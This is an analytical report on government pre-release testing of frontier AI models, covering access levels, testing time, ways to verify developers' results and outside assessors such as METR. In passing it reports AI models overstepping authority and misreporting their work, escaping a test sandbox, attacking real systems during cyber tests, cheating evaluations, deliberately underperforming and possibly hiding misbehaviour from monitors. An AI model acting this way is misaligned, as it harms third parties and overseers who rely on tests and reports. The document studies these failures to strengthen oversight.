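The first releases after August gave some idea of how the government used its new position. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, and told UK AISI that no organisation outside the United States had access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI had tested.

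Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's account of the report, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Nothing published shows whether American testers finished with GPT-6 Astra before the British began, as this policy would require, or whether OpenAI was an exception.

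The request, as reported, concerns who tests first and does not forbid British testing, but going second can leave the British no time to test before release. If a company finishes a model 30 days before its planned partner release and American testers use all 30, the British can start only on the day of the release, unless the company postpones it. In 2024 the two institutes planned to give companies their feedback together, and as recently as July 2026 they tested Kimi K3 jointly.

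The American reason has some merit, because every extra tester is another place from which a powerful hacking model could leak or escape, and UK AISI had caused a serious accident only weeks before. But the British government also has hospitals, banks and power stations to protect, and many of them use the same software as American ones. The United States also loses by excluding UK AISI, whose tests of Astra found behaviour that OpenAI's own comparison had not predicted. British officials quoted in the Financial Times saw the exclusion as part of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, but the White House request is a simpler explanation for Anthropic's decision if the request came before the launch.

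Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute's "trusted relationships" still gave it access to a range of models representing jumps in capability across the industry. He may be right, but the institute did not choose those models. Its friendly relationship with Anthropic was not enough to get it Mythos 5.1, because the company also had to consider the wishes of the US government, which had recently shown that it could take a model off the market.

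### For and against voluntary testing

Supporters of the voluntary system can point to how much companies have shown their testers. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, internal rules and the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and Anthropic handed over a list of weaknesses it already knew about. A company might be more reluctant to give that list to a regulator that could fine it. OpenAI and UK AISI could also change a test from one week to the next, while the EU's AI Office has to complete formal steps before it can evaluate a model. These are good reasons to expect companies to be more open when testing is voluntary, but nobody has compared the same company under both systems, and a regulator with a right of access might obtain the same material and more.

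The evidence that the system works also comes largely from the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote the accounts of their 2025 tests and chose the examples. They had little reason to publish a case in which they ignored a finding, and the institutes might lose access if they published one. The published record probably makes the system look better than it is, though it is impossible to say by how much.

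Industry lawyers have different objections. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in its analysis of the June order that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become standards that companies cannot safely ignore. Because the criteria are secret, developers may not know in advance whether their model is covered, and nobody outside government can comment on the criteria. Developers would show valuable technology to an intelligence agency under terms still to be negotiated, and foreign developers might break their own countries' rules by doing so. Companies chosen as trusted partners could gain an advantage over competitors that have to wait.

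Critics who want binding rules worry that developers can refuse testing, while Ropes & Gray worries that developers are not free to refuse. Both problems can exist at once. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may feel obliged to cooperate, yet the public has no assurance that anyone will test the next model or that officials will apply the same terms to the company's competitors. A law could set the period of access and the criteria for coverage, but it would also give companies specific terms to challenge in court.

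Parliament has also found UK AISI hard to question. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that the institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when members would be away. The delay may have been an administrative failure, but the committee was investigating AI and had no published agreement showing what the companies had promised.

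None of the published evaluations described here led a company to cancel a release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October 2026, because of its own tests. In Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work accurately. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though UK AISI had already reported the same kind of overreach in that model.

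## The access a government tester needs

A developer that agrees to government testing must decide how much access to give testers. Charnock and colleagues divide this into access to the model itself, information about it, and time to work on it. A shortage of one can make the others less useful. For example, UK AISI and Apollo Research had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and a tester can make little use of extensive documentation in that time.

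### Model, information and time

With black-box access, a tester sends the model requests and reads its answers. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers the model computes to produce an answer, or permission to fine-tune the model on the tester's own examples. White-box access adds the rest of the model's internals, including activations (the values a network computes while processing a request) and gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output).

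A language model builds an answer by giving every possible next word a probability, and grey-box access can include those probabilities, which can save testers a lot of work. Suppose a model names a certain restricted chemical in one answer out of a thousand. A tester who can only read answers needs about 3,000 of them to be 95 percent sure of seeing the name at least once, while a tester who can see the probabilities may be able to read off the 0.1 percent directly. This doesn't work when nobody can write down the dangerous answer in advance. A 32-step attack on a network can succeed in countless ways, so a cyber tester mostly has to rely on repeated attempts.

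A developer can share information about the model's training data, the set-up in which the model will run (its standing instructions, tools and permissions), the company's own evaluations, and its safeguards. It can provide a summary or the full records for each. For its own evaluations, the minimum is a yes or no, as when OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an attestation has some value because a false one would be a lie on record, but a tester cannot learn from it how the company ran its tests.

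The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues expect testers with three weeks or less to usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they cannot design new tests, build tools around the model or rerun what failed. Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing period, because testers who can see the model's output probabilities need fewer samples to get steady results. The gain is limited, though. A backdoor, meaning a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, is very hard to find from answers alone, even for a tester who has read everything about the training data.

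### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels. At AL1, the tester has black-box access to several versions of the model, with and without refusals, and to copies saved during training. The tester can also read the model's written reasoning and switch its filters on and off. The company lists the dual-use topics in the training data, discloses the standing instructions and states its own results without supporting evidence. This access removes the most basic false negatives, because the tester no longer mistakes a refusal or a blocked answer for inability. A tester who never thinks of the right prompt will still miss an ability. The main security risk is that a dishonest tester could misuse a version that refuses nothing. The company also needs staff to set up accounts and answer questions.

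The paper treats AL1 as the minimum under the Code, suited to small updates and low-risk models. Its description of AL1 testers as too rushed to rerun or design tests is inconsistent with its list, which gives them at least 20 business days, the same as at AL2. Going by the list, the testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got less than AL1 access.

AL2 adds fine-tuning on the tester's data, control over how the model picks its words, the probabilities, the filters' verdict on each request, and a detailed account of how the company ran its own evaluations. It removes false negatives where the model has an ability but seldom displays it when asked, because a short round of training on examples may bring it out. However, the tester then holds a recipe for bringing out harmful abilities and a record of the requests that get past the filters, both of which a criminal would like to have. Charnock and colleagues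 call AL2 clearly within developers' reach, but they cite only separate precedents, such as OpenAI's offer of supervised fine-tuning in 2023, and no tester who received everything in AL2.

At AL3 the tester also sees activations and gradients, the full logs of the company's tests, the thresholds at which filters act, and a breakdown of the training data, and has more than 20 business days to work. With this access, the tester might find backdoors and deliberately hidden abilities that querying misses. The evidence for this benefit comes from open-weight models, because no outside evaluator had piloted such access on a closed model when the paper appeared. AL3 is the riskiest level for the developer, since a person with activations and gradients might reconstruct parts of the model. The company's specialists would also have to supervise the work for longer.

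### The items a tester may ask for

| Item | Question it answers | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced-safeguard version | Is the model unable to do this, or does it only refuse? | AL1 |
| Written reasoning | Did a refusal, a broken tool or a suspicion of being tested cause the failure? | AL1 |
| Earlier checkpoints (copies saved during training) | When did an ability appear, and did it later vanish from the scores? | AL1 |
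| Training information | What should the model know, and has it seen the test questions? | Topics at AL1, full breakdown at AL3 |
| Developer's results and logs | Do the two sides' findings agree, and if not, why? | Assertions at AL1, methods at AL2, logs at AL3 |
| Fine-tuning | What could a determined user or thief train it to do? | AL2 |
| Activations or weights | Do the model's internals reveal an ability that its answers do not? | Activations at AL3, a copy of the weights at none |
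| Release version with its safeguards | What will the public get? | No separate entry |

UK AISI's testers could tell only by reading GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning that the model had sometimes recognized that a reply was automated and gone ahead anyway.

Some kinds of access are much more useful together, such as information about the training data and the ability to fine-tune the model. A developer may explain a low biology score by saying that it removed hazardous material from the training data. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that such filtering works on open-weight protein models but may not survive fine-tuning. The developer's explanation can therefore be true but give little reassurance about a model that anyone can download and retrain. If outsiders cannot retrain the model, a fine-tuning test mainly shows what a thief could do with stolen weights. The British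 institute considered fine-tuning from the start, since the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* listed secure fine-tuning methods among those it might develop.

### Matching access to the question

An official checking a cyber score needs the conditions of the original test more than access to the model's internals. Irregular, a security-testing company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Reproducing the 86 would take the same version of the model, the same tools and the same limit on computing power. The limit matters because the AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising it changes both the measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks that models can solve. The official would also want the logs, because some "solved" challenges may reflect a flaw in the test. In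 July the institute reported cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. Neither model solved any challenge in Irregular's hardest group, and that result is much harder to check than the 86 because better elicitation might have produced a solution.

Testing safeguards requires the release version of the model, the ability to switch off its protections one at a time, and several rounds of attack and repair. Weights and training data are of little use for this. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on a new model, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. A government could keep its own collection of old jailbreaks and do the same.

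A tester needs the deepest access to judge whether a model is hiding abilities, and even that may not be enough. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published an auditing game that tested ten ways of detecting deliberate underperformance. One team fine-tuned several models, some to hide what they could do, and another team tried to tell which were which but could not do so reliably. The black-box methods failed against models that convincingly imitated a weaker model. Methods that used the models' internals looked more promising but also failed at times. Training on the task brought the hidden ability back, though it sometimes raised the honest models' scores as well.

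That last result makes fine-tuning a good test of what a model can do, but a poor test of whether it was underperforming on purpose. An official who learns that a model can do something dangerous after a few training examples knows what matters for release, whether or not the model had been holding back. A government that can press for only one kind of deeper access therefore has a reason to choose fine-tuning over activations. That reason is not conclusive, because people had trained the models in the game to underperform, and a model that came to underperform in some other way might keep doing so after fine-tuning.

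### When black-box access was enough

Charnock and colleagues argue that testers cannot reach high confidence by querying a model, because there are too many possible requests to cover. Yet some of the most important government findings did not depend on access to a model's internals. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of UK AISI's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* describes an earlier British test of an Anthropic model, in which publicly available jailbreaks defeated the safeguards in most cases. Once testers connected that model to bioinformatics software, it matched and sometimes beat human experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences.

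These were all positive findings, and a positive finding needs only a success. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a completed task conclusively establishes a lower bound on what a system can do. The cheating results qualify this slightly, because a model that reaches the flag through a hole in the test has shown that it can find holes in tests, which may not be the ability in question. The principle still holds if testers have the logs and can check how the model succeeded.

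Black-box access is therefore enough to support an alarming result but not a clean one. More access would add little to the verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved the institute's hardest network in every attempt, but it could add a lot for a model that scores just below a biological threshold. Civil Service World notes that the Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol configurations in UK AISI's July tests were not commercially available, so the British testers did not have ordinary customer access. Something close to AL1 is the least access that has worked for measuring ability.

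The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes a scheme in which quick automated tests come first and a worrying or surprising result triggers deeper ones. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but a hidden ability would produce an unremarkable result and so would not trigger the deeper tests. The institute lists false negatives in the quick tests as an open question. Running the deeper tests on an occasional model with a clean result would show how often the quick tests miss something.

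### Thirty days and five days

According to the institute's 2024 account, quick tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Standard tests, which include hand-made elicitation and some expert attacks on the model, take one to two weeks, and the deepest tests take several weeks. Running all three kinds in sequence would take longer than the 30 days that the American order of June 2026 allows, so a tester has to choose among them. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days, about what the European Code recommends. The schedule below is hypothetical but follows these durations where possible.

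| Days | Work in a 30-day window | The same work in five days |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Set-up: connect the model, confirm the version, repeat a few of the developer's tests | One day, if the tools work first time |
| 4–7 | Automated tests in every risk area | Two days, in one or two areas |
| 8–15 | Elicitation: new prompts and tools, fine-tuning, long cyber exercises | None; testers reuse the previous model's prompts |
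| 16–22 | Expert trials with biologists, chemists and hackers | None |
| 23–26 | Analysis: read logs, look for cheating, estimate uncertainty, write up | One day |
| 27–30 | The developer replies and fixes faults; testers check the fixes | One day for comments, no second test |

Five days can be enough to find that a model has alarming capabilities. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model opened to users, though it covered one risk area and they called it preliminary. Officials cannot rely on a low score from a five-day test, because testers drop elicitation and expert trials when time is that short.

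Even a single exercise can fill the week. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of about 15 hours, 12 attempts in a row on the institute's hardest network would take about seven and a half days. Running them in parallel saves time only if the developer supplies enough computing capacity, which a tester should arrange before testing begins. Some work takes longer than 30 days. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ran for eight weeks, so a government can run such a trial only on a model that is already available and then estimate what a newer one would change. The tests must also be ready beforehand. The AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours building its evaluations in its first year.

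Actual testing periods vary widely. British testers worked back and forth with OpenAI for about two months before ChatGPT Agent came out, but had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The American figure of 30 days was a compromise between the draft order, which allowed up to 90, and technology companies, which wanted 14, according to NDTV's *Trump Orders AI Developers To Share Models With Government Before Release*. It is unknown how much of the 30 days developers grant in practice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in the autumn the administration declined to produce key documents about its unpublished framework, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

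### Theft, accidents and trade secrets

A developer's most serious objection to giving a government a copy of the weights is that they could then be stolen from the government too. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had yet reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. At that level a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, but not the best state hackers. A developer could reasonably ask whether a testing institute would protect the weights any better.

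For most purposes the institute doesn't need its own copy of the model. Testers can fine-tune the model and even study its activations by sending instructions to the developer's servers and receiving the results, or they can work on the developer's premises. Classified testing, which CAISI's agreements allow, is harder. Officials will not send a secret attack method to a company's ordinary servers, so either the model has to enter a government-approved system or cleared officials have to test it in a secure room at the company. Hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other might one day make both arrangements unnecessary, but Charnock and colleagues judge that it must first become more efficient and easier to operate.

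Working in a secure room requires the tester's specialists to travel, may prevent them from using their usual tools, and may let the company see which questions they ask. These rooms are better for reading sensitive documents, such as logs and filter thresholds, than for running a month of cyber exercises.

The model being tested can also endanger systems outside the test. UK AISI's accident of July 2026 gave developers reason for caution. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The institute described its security changes in October and acknowledged that work remained. Anthropic also disclosed that, during external testing, Claude Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in a partner's sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and read files outside it, an incident the company rated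 as low severity. It is therefore fair for a developer to require containment. Testing on the developer's premises would not guarantee it, since Anthropic was also reviewing Claude security tests that had involved real systems.

Access that looks harmless can reveal trade secrets. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and design from its output probabilities alone. Evaluators who work with several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues propose precautions common in other industries: confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, records of every file opened, and permissions that match each person's task. A company worried about revealing its designs can also give evaluators deep access to the model but few documents about it.

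### Cost to the developer and models that change

Every safeguard on access takes up the developer's staff time, and waiting loses it sales. White House advisers, including the investor David Sacks, have warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, Hindustan Times reports. With a standing contact at the company and a common protocol, the two sides would not have to renegotiate terms for each model. Charnock and colleagues add that companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires, so the benefits may outweigh the burden. This argument is weak for AL2 or AL3, since the companies have mostly volunteered for shallower access.

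Starting earlier would help more. Developers can already approach the government during development, so testers could set up and do much of their elicitation on a near-final checkpoint. But earlier testing strengthens the last objection, that the model may change after the test. UK AISI's 2025 alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.5, for example, used a pre-release snapshot. Safeguards can change even faster than models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June. By 11 June the company had changed the safeguards on using the model to develop other advanced language models, so a test of those safeguards finished on 9 June would already have been out of date.

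The remedy is to spend most of the 30 days testing the checkpoint and the last few repeating the main tests on the version to be released. Large changes after release would trigger another round of testing. The AI Security Institute suggested in 2024 that major updates, new tools such as web search, and the opening of a fine-tuning service should count as large changes. The Fable 5 case shows that testers can keep up with a change when the developer wants them to. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, though the new filter blocked more harmless coding requests.

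## Checking a developer's results

Thirty days are too few for a government institute to repeat everything a developer has tested, so officials will often have to rely on the developer's own results. Checking those results involves three separate questions:

1. Did the developer run the reported test on the reported model?
2. Did it run the test properly?
3. Does its conclusion follow from the result?

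A developer's results can mislead even if only one part of the evaluation is flawed. Suppose a company reports that its model solved 10 of 40 hacking tasks, below its threshold of 15. The company might have tested an earlier checkpoint, given the model a broken tool, or chosen the threshold for no good reason. No technical method can detect all three problems.

| Method | Right model? | Run properly? | Conclusion sound? |
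|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning a sample | Only if the checker knows which version is answering | Partly | No |
| Reading logs | Weakly, since the developer keeps the logs | Yes, if they are complete | Supplies evidence |
| Secure hardware | Yes, if nobody has tampered with it | Shows only that the agreed program ran | No |
| Cryptographic proof | Yes | No | No |
| Outside assessors | Yes, with access to internal records | Yes, with the same access | Yes, as a judgement |

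### Rerunning tests and reading logs

An official who checks results by rerunning tasks collects all the developer's results before choosing which tasks to repeat, since a developer that knew the sample in advance could run only those tasks carefully. Suppose the company in the invented report wrongly recorded five solved tasks as failures, and correcting them would put the model at the threshold. Ten tasks drawn at random from all 40 would include at least one of the five 78 percent of the time. Ten drawn from the 30 recorded failures would do so 89 percent of the time, so sampling mostly from the failures is more likely to find this kind of error.

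A rerun can contradict a developer's report even if the developer was honest. A developer that made only a few attempts can miss a rare success, and a checker who then sees one has shown that the original test was weak. A dozen reruns of UK AISI's hardest network would cost only about $2,000 in computing at GPT-6.2 Astra's median, but recreating the original conditions is harder. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic cautioned in November 2026 that even the way answer options are arranged can change a result, and advised developers to document their test configurations so that others can reproduce them.

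With a full log, a checker can also restart a test from the middle to see how often a model repeats a behavior, which the original transcript alone cannot show. After Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during UK AISI's July tests, Anthropic replayed the exercise from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models (Kumari 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

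Developers have far too many logs for people to read. In July 2026 Anthropic had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet, and found three break-ins at real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in. Staff came across the set in August while assembling material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This review found no further incident of similar severity. METR had not spotted anything itself, but having to prepare files for an outsider led the company to the missing transcripts.

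An outsider could check such a scan by reading some of the transcripts that the first pass did not flag, though this catches only common faults. If 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts were all clean, the rule of three would put the rate of missed incidents below about 0.1 percent, but up to about 470,000 incidents could still have been missed. The logs must also be complete. METR argued in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, and that companies should therefore treat the tools that record it as critical to security.

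### Hardware that signs its results

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area where a program can run without even the computer's owner being able to read or alter it. For a capability test, the developer would load its encrypted model and the government would load its encrypted questions, and neither could see what the other had loaded. The chip would compute a short code, called a hash, from everything loaded. The hash changes if anyone alters the program or the model's weights. After running the test, the chip would sign the hash and the score with a secret key stored only in the chip. Officials would check the signature, and at release they could compare the hash with that of the launched model.

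In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge built a prototype, described in *Attestable Audits*, that ran typical benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model. A 2024 study of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, found that secure mode slowed most language-model queries by less than 7 percent. Testing a frontier model that runs across many chips and spends days using tools in a simulated network would be a much larger undertaking, and each tool would have to run inside the sealed area or be trusted separately.

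The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. In October 2025 a team including researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted such keys from Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing under $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the developer being examined normally has because it owns the machine. This serious weakness is a reason to run such tests in a data centre that the developer does not control.

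### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip. Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that a computation was done correctly, which reveals nothing else about the computation. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. After each reply, it generates a proof that anyone can check against the commitment without seeing the weights. If someone swaps the model, the check fails.

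The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with about 400 billion parameters, roughly 17 billion of them active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports the time, computing and storage required. Making the fingerprint takes 39 minutes, once per model. One H100 then produces proofs at about 110 tokens a second, using 72 to 94 times as much computing as ordinary use of the model. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

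At these speeds, the method suits some tests much better than others. One chip would need about an hour and a half to make the proofs for a 600-question chemistry test the size of DualChem, with each question and answer within 1,024 tokens, and a checker would need under three hours to verify them. The same chip would need ten and a half days to make the proofs for a single attempt at a cyber exercise with the 100-million-token limit that UK AISI used for Mythos Preview, even if the method worked unchanged at that length. Those proofs would take up nearly two terabytes. Using more chips would reduce the time but not the total computation.

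FlashProve does its arithmetic in whole numbers, while companies normally run models on rounded decimals, and small differences can change which word comes next. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, notes that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. A developer would have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check. The FlashProve team proved the protocol's security in Lean, but does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree.

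Most importantly, the proof covers only the model's replies, not the testing around them. A developer could make 100 attempts, discard the three that succeeded and supply valid proofs for the other 97. To prevent this, the checker has to fix the prompts, the number of attempts and the source of randomness beforehand. The proofs may be more useful for linking the model that was tested to the one that is released. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with AI pacing requirements, and ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* adds that a regulator could demand proof that a company serves only approved models. This would partly address the concern that a model changes after its test. Anthropic has not announced any plan to build the method into its commercial services.

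### METR's review of October 2026

Judging whether a conclusion follows from the evidence requires someone to read the argument. METR has done this repeatedly for Anthropic, which publishes risk reports explaining why it believes its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For a review in March 2026, Anthropic showed METR five passages it had withheld from the public and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

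Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 report raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment here means a model acting on aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

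METR responded on 20 October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company commented, but none altered a conclusion. The reviewers had Anthropic's account of its tests but not the underlying records, so they could assess the reasoning but had little way to confirm that the tests had gone as described.

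The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

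The doubts matter more to a government than the agreement, because they concern methods that Anthropic may use again on more capable models, while the agreement concerns the models of July 2026 and will lapse as models improve. The doubts were not new. In March, METR questioned the strength of some of the company's reasoning and warned that tests lose value when a model recognises them. In May, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about models automating research.

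METR disagreed more sharply with Anthropic once it had deeper access. On 5 November, after about 11 weeks with internal data and staff interviews, it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what the private text added. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private report gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was accurate, but an official who saw only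 that would have thought the company was further from the threshold.

METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could say so and describe what was missing. In its pilot with four companies earlier in the year, METR had reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the November redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable argument against publication, but a much weaker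 one against showing the evidence to a few officials in confidence.

### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun hosting outside reviewers instead of commissioning reviews. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could verify safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

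OpenAI followed in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The two companies therefore use "embedded" for arrangements with different terms.

Earlier visits suggest that people working inside a company can find problems that outsiders would miss. METR lists two exercises in which its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents, one at Anthropic in March 2026 and one at OpenAI in October, where a colleague from Redwood Research joined them. They found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

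Anthropic likened its assessors to the resident examiners whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, while no law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to keep its assessors. SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* in September that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and the terms announced in October gave METR no legal power. Ending the arrangement would embarrass a company that has praised it in public, which offers some protection, but that protection weakens when the company has most to hide.

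### Who pays and who chooses

METR takes no fees for its assessments and is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so it does not need any one company's money, though it still needs the companies' consent to get access. SE Gyges points to social ties between METR's staff and AI companies' employees, and to the research centre where both work, and argues that METR would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants. METR itself discloses these ties.

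So far the record doesn't suggest that METR holds back, since Anthropic widened METR's access after the blunt verdict of May 2026. But one company's tolerance of criticism is weak evidence of how others would treat a less prominent evaluator, especially one that depended on their fees.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed a standards body funded by the frontier companies. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Taylor, who set up the American testing institute, thinks its early mistake was not placing government teams inside the AI laboratories, which it lacked the money and access to do. He cites NIST's scheme for validating cryptographic products, which has run since 1995. Manufacturers pay private laboratories to do the testing, but the government accredits the laboratories,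 reviews their reports and issues the certificates.

This suggests that who pays a verifier matters less than who approves it and who can reject its work. The audits that Illinois will require lack the first control, because the state does not license the auditors. In *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, one supporter of the FRONTIER Act bill hopes for a competitive market of verifiers. Such a market would have the same weakness if developers could choose the most lenient verifier. Verifiers may also find little internal auditing to build on at the companies, since Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve safety policies zero for internal audit.

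### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation shows how relying on a company's own checkers can go wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing ran its own unit for this, choosing and paying the staff. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

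Anyone checking a developer's AI results has to ask about much the same failures. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during flight testing but did not send the FAA certification documents detailing the change, and key FAA engineers told the inspector general they were unaware of it. Officials were therefore relying on an assessment of a different version. Boeing also assumed in its safety case that pilots would react to a malfunction within seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and judged the outcome catastrophic. A House committee reported in 2020 that at least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the employees in this role who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

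After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress still let the FAA delegate certification work but changed the terms. A December 2020 law gave the FAA the power to approve the individuals who act on its behalf, and barred it from delegating certain decisions on critical systems until it had validated the assumptions about how pilots would respond. An AI regulator could divide the work similarly by letting accredited private verifiers confirm which model the developer tested and how, while its own staff examine the assumptions used to conclude from a score that risk is low.

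The aviation analogy has limits. Flying became very safe during decades of delegation, so the case counts more against particular terms of delegation than against delegation itself. Boeing also admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled FAA staff directly about MCAS, so some of the deception bypassed the delegated unit. And aircraft inspectors work from detailed standards that AI evaluators lack, which makes it harder to tell when a private verifier of AI results has made a mistake.

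METR's staff also differ from the Boeing employees, whom Boeing paid but the law obliged to act for the FAA. Anthropic does not pay METR's staff, and they owe the US government no comparable duty.

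## What a government can do with the results

An official who has a test result and some idea of how far to trust it can do nothing, advise the developer, strengthen public defences, ask for a staged release, impose conditions on the release, or block it. These responses run roughly from mildest to harshest for the developer. Officials can combine them and need not try them in that order.

### Six responses and the powers they need

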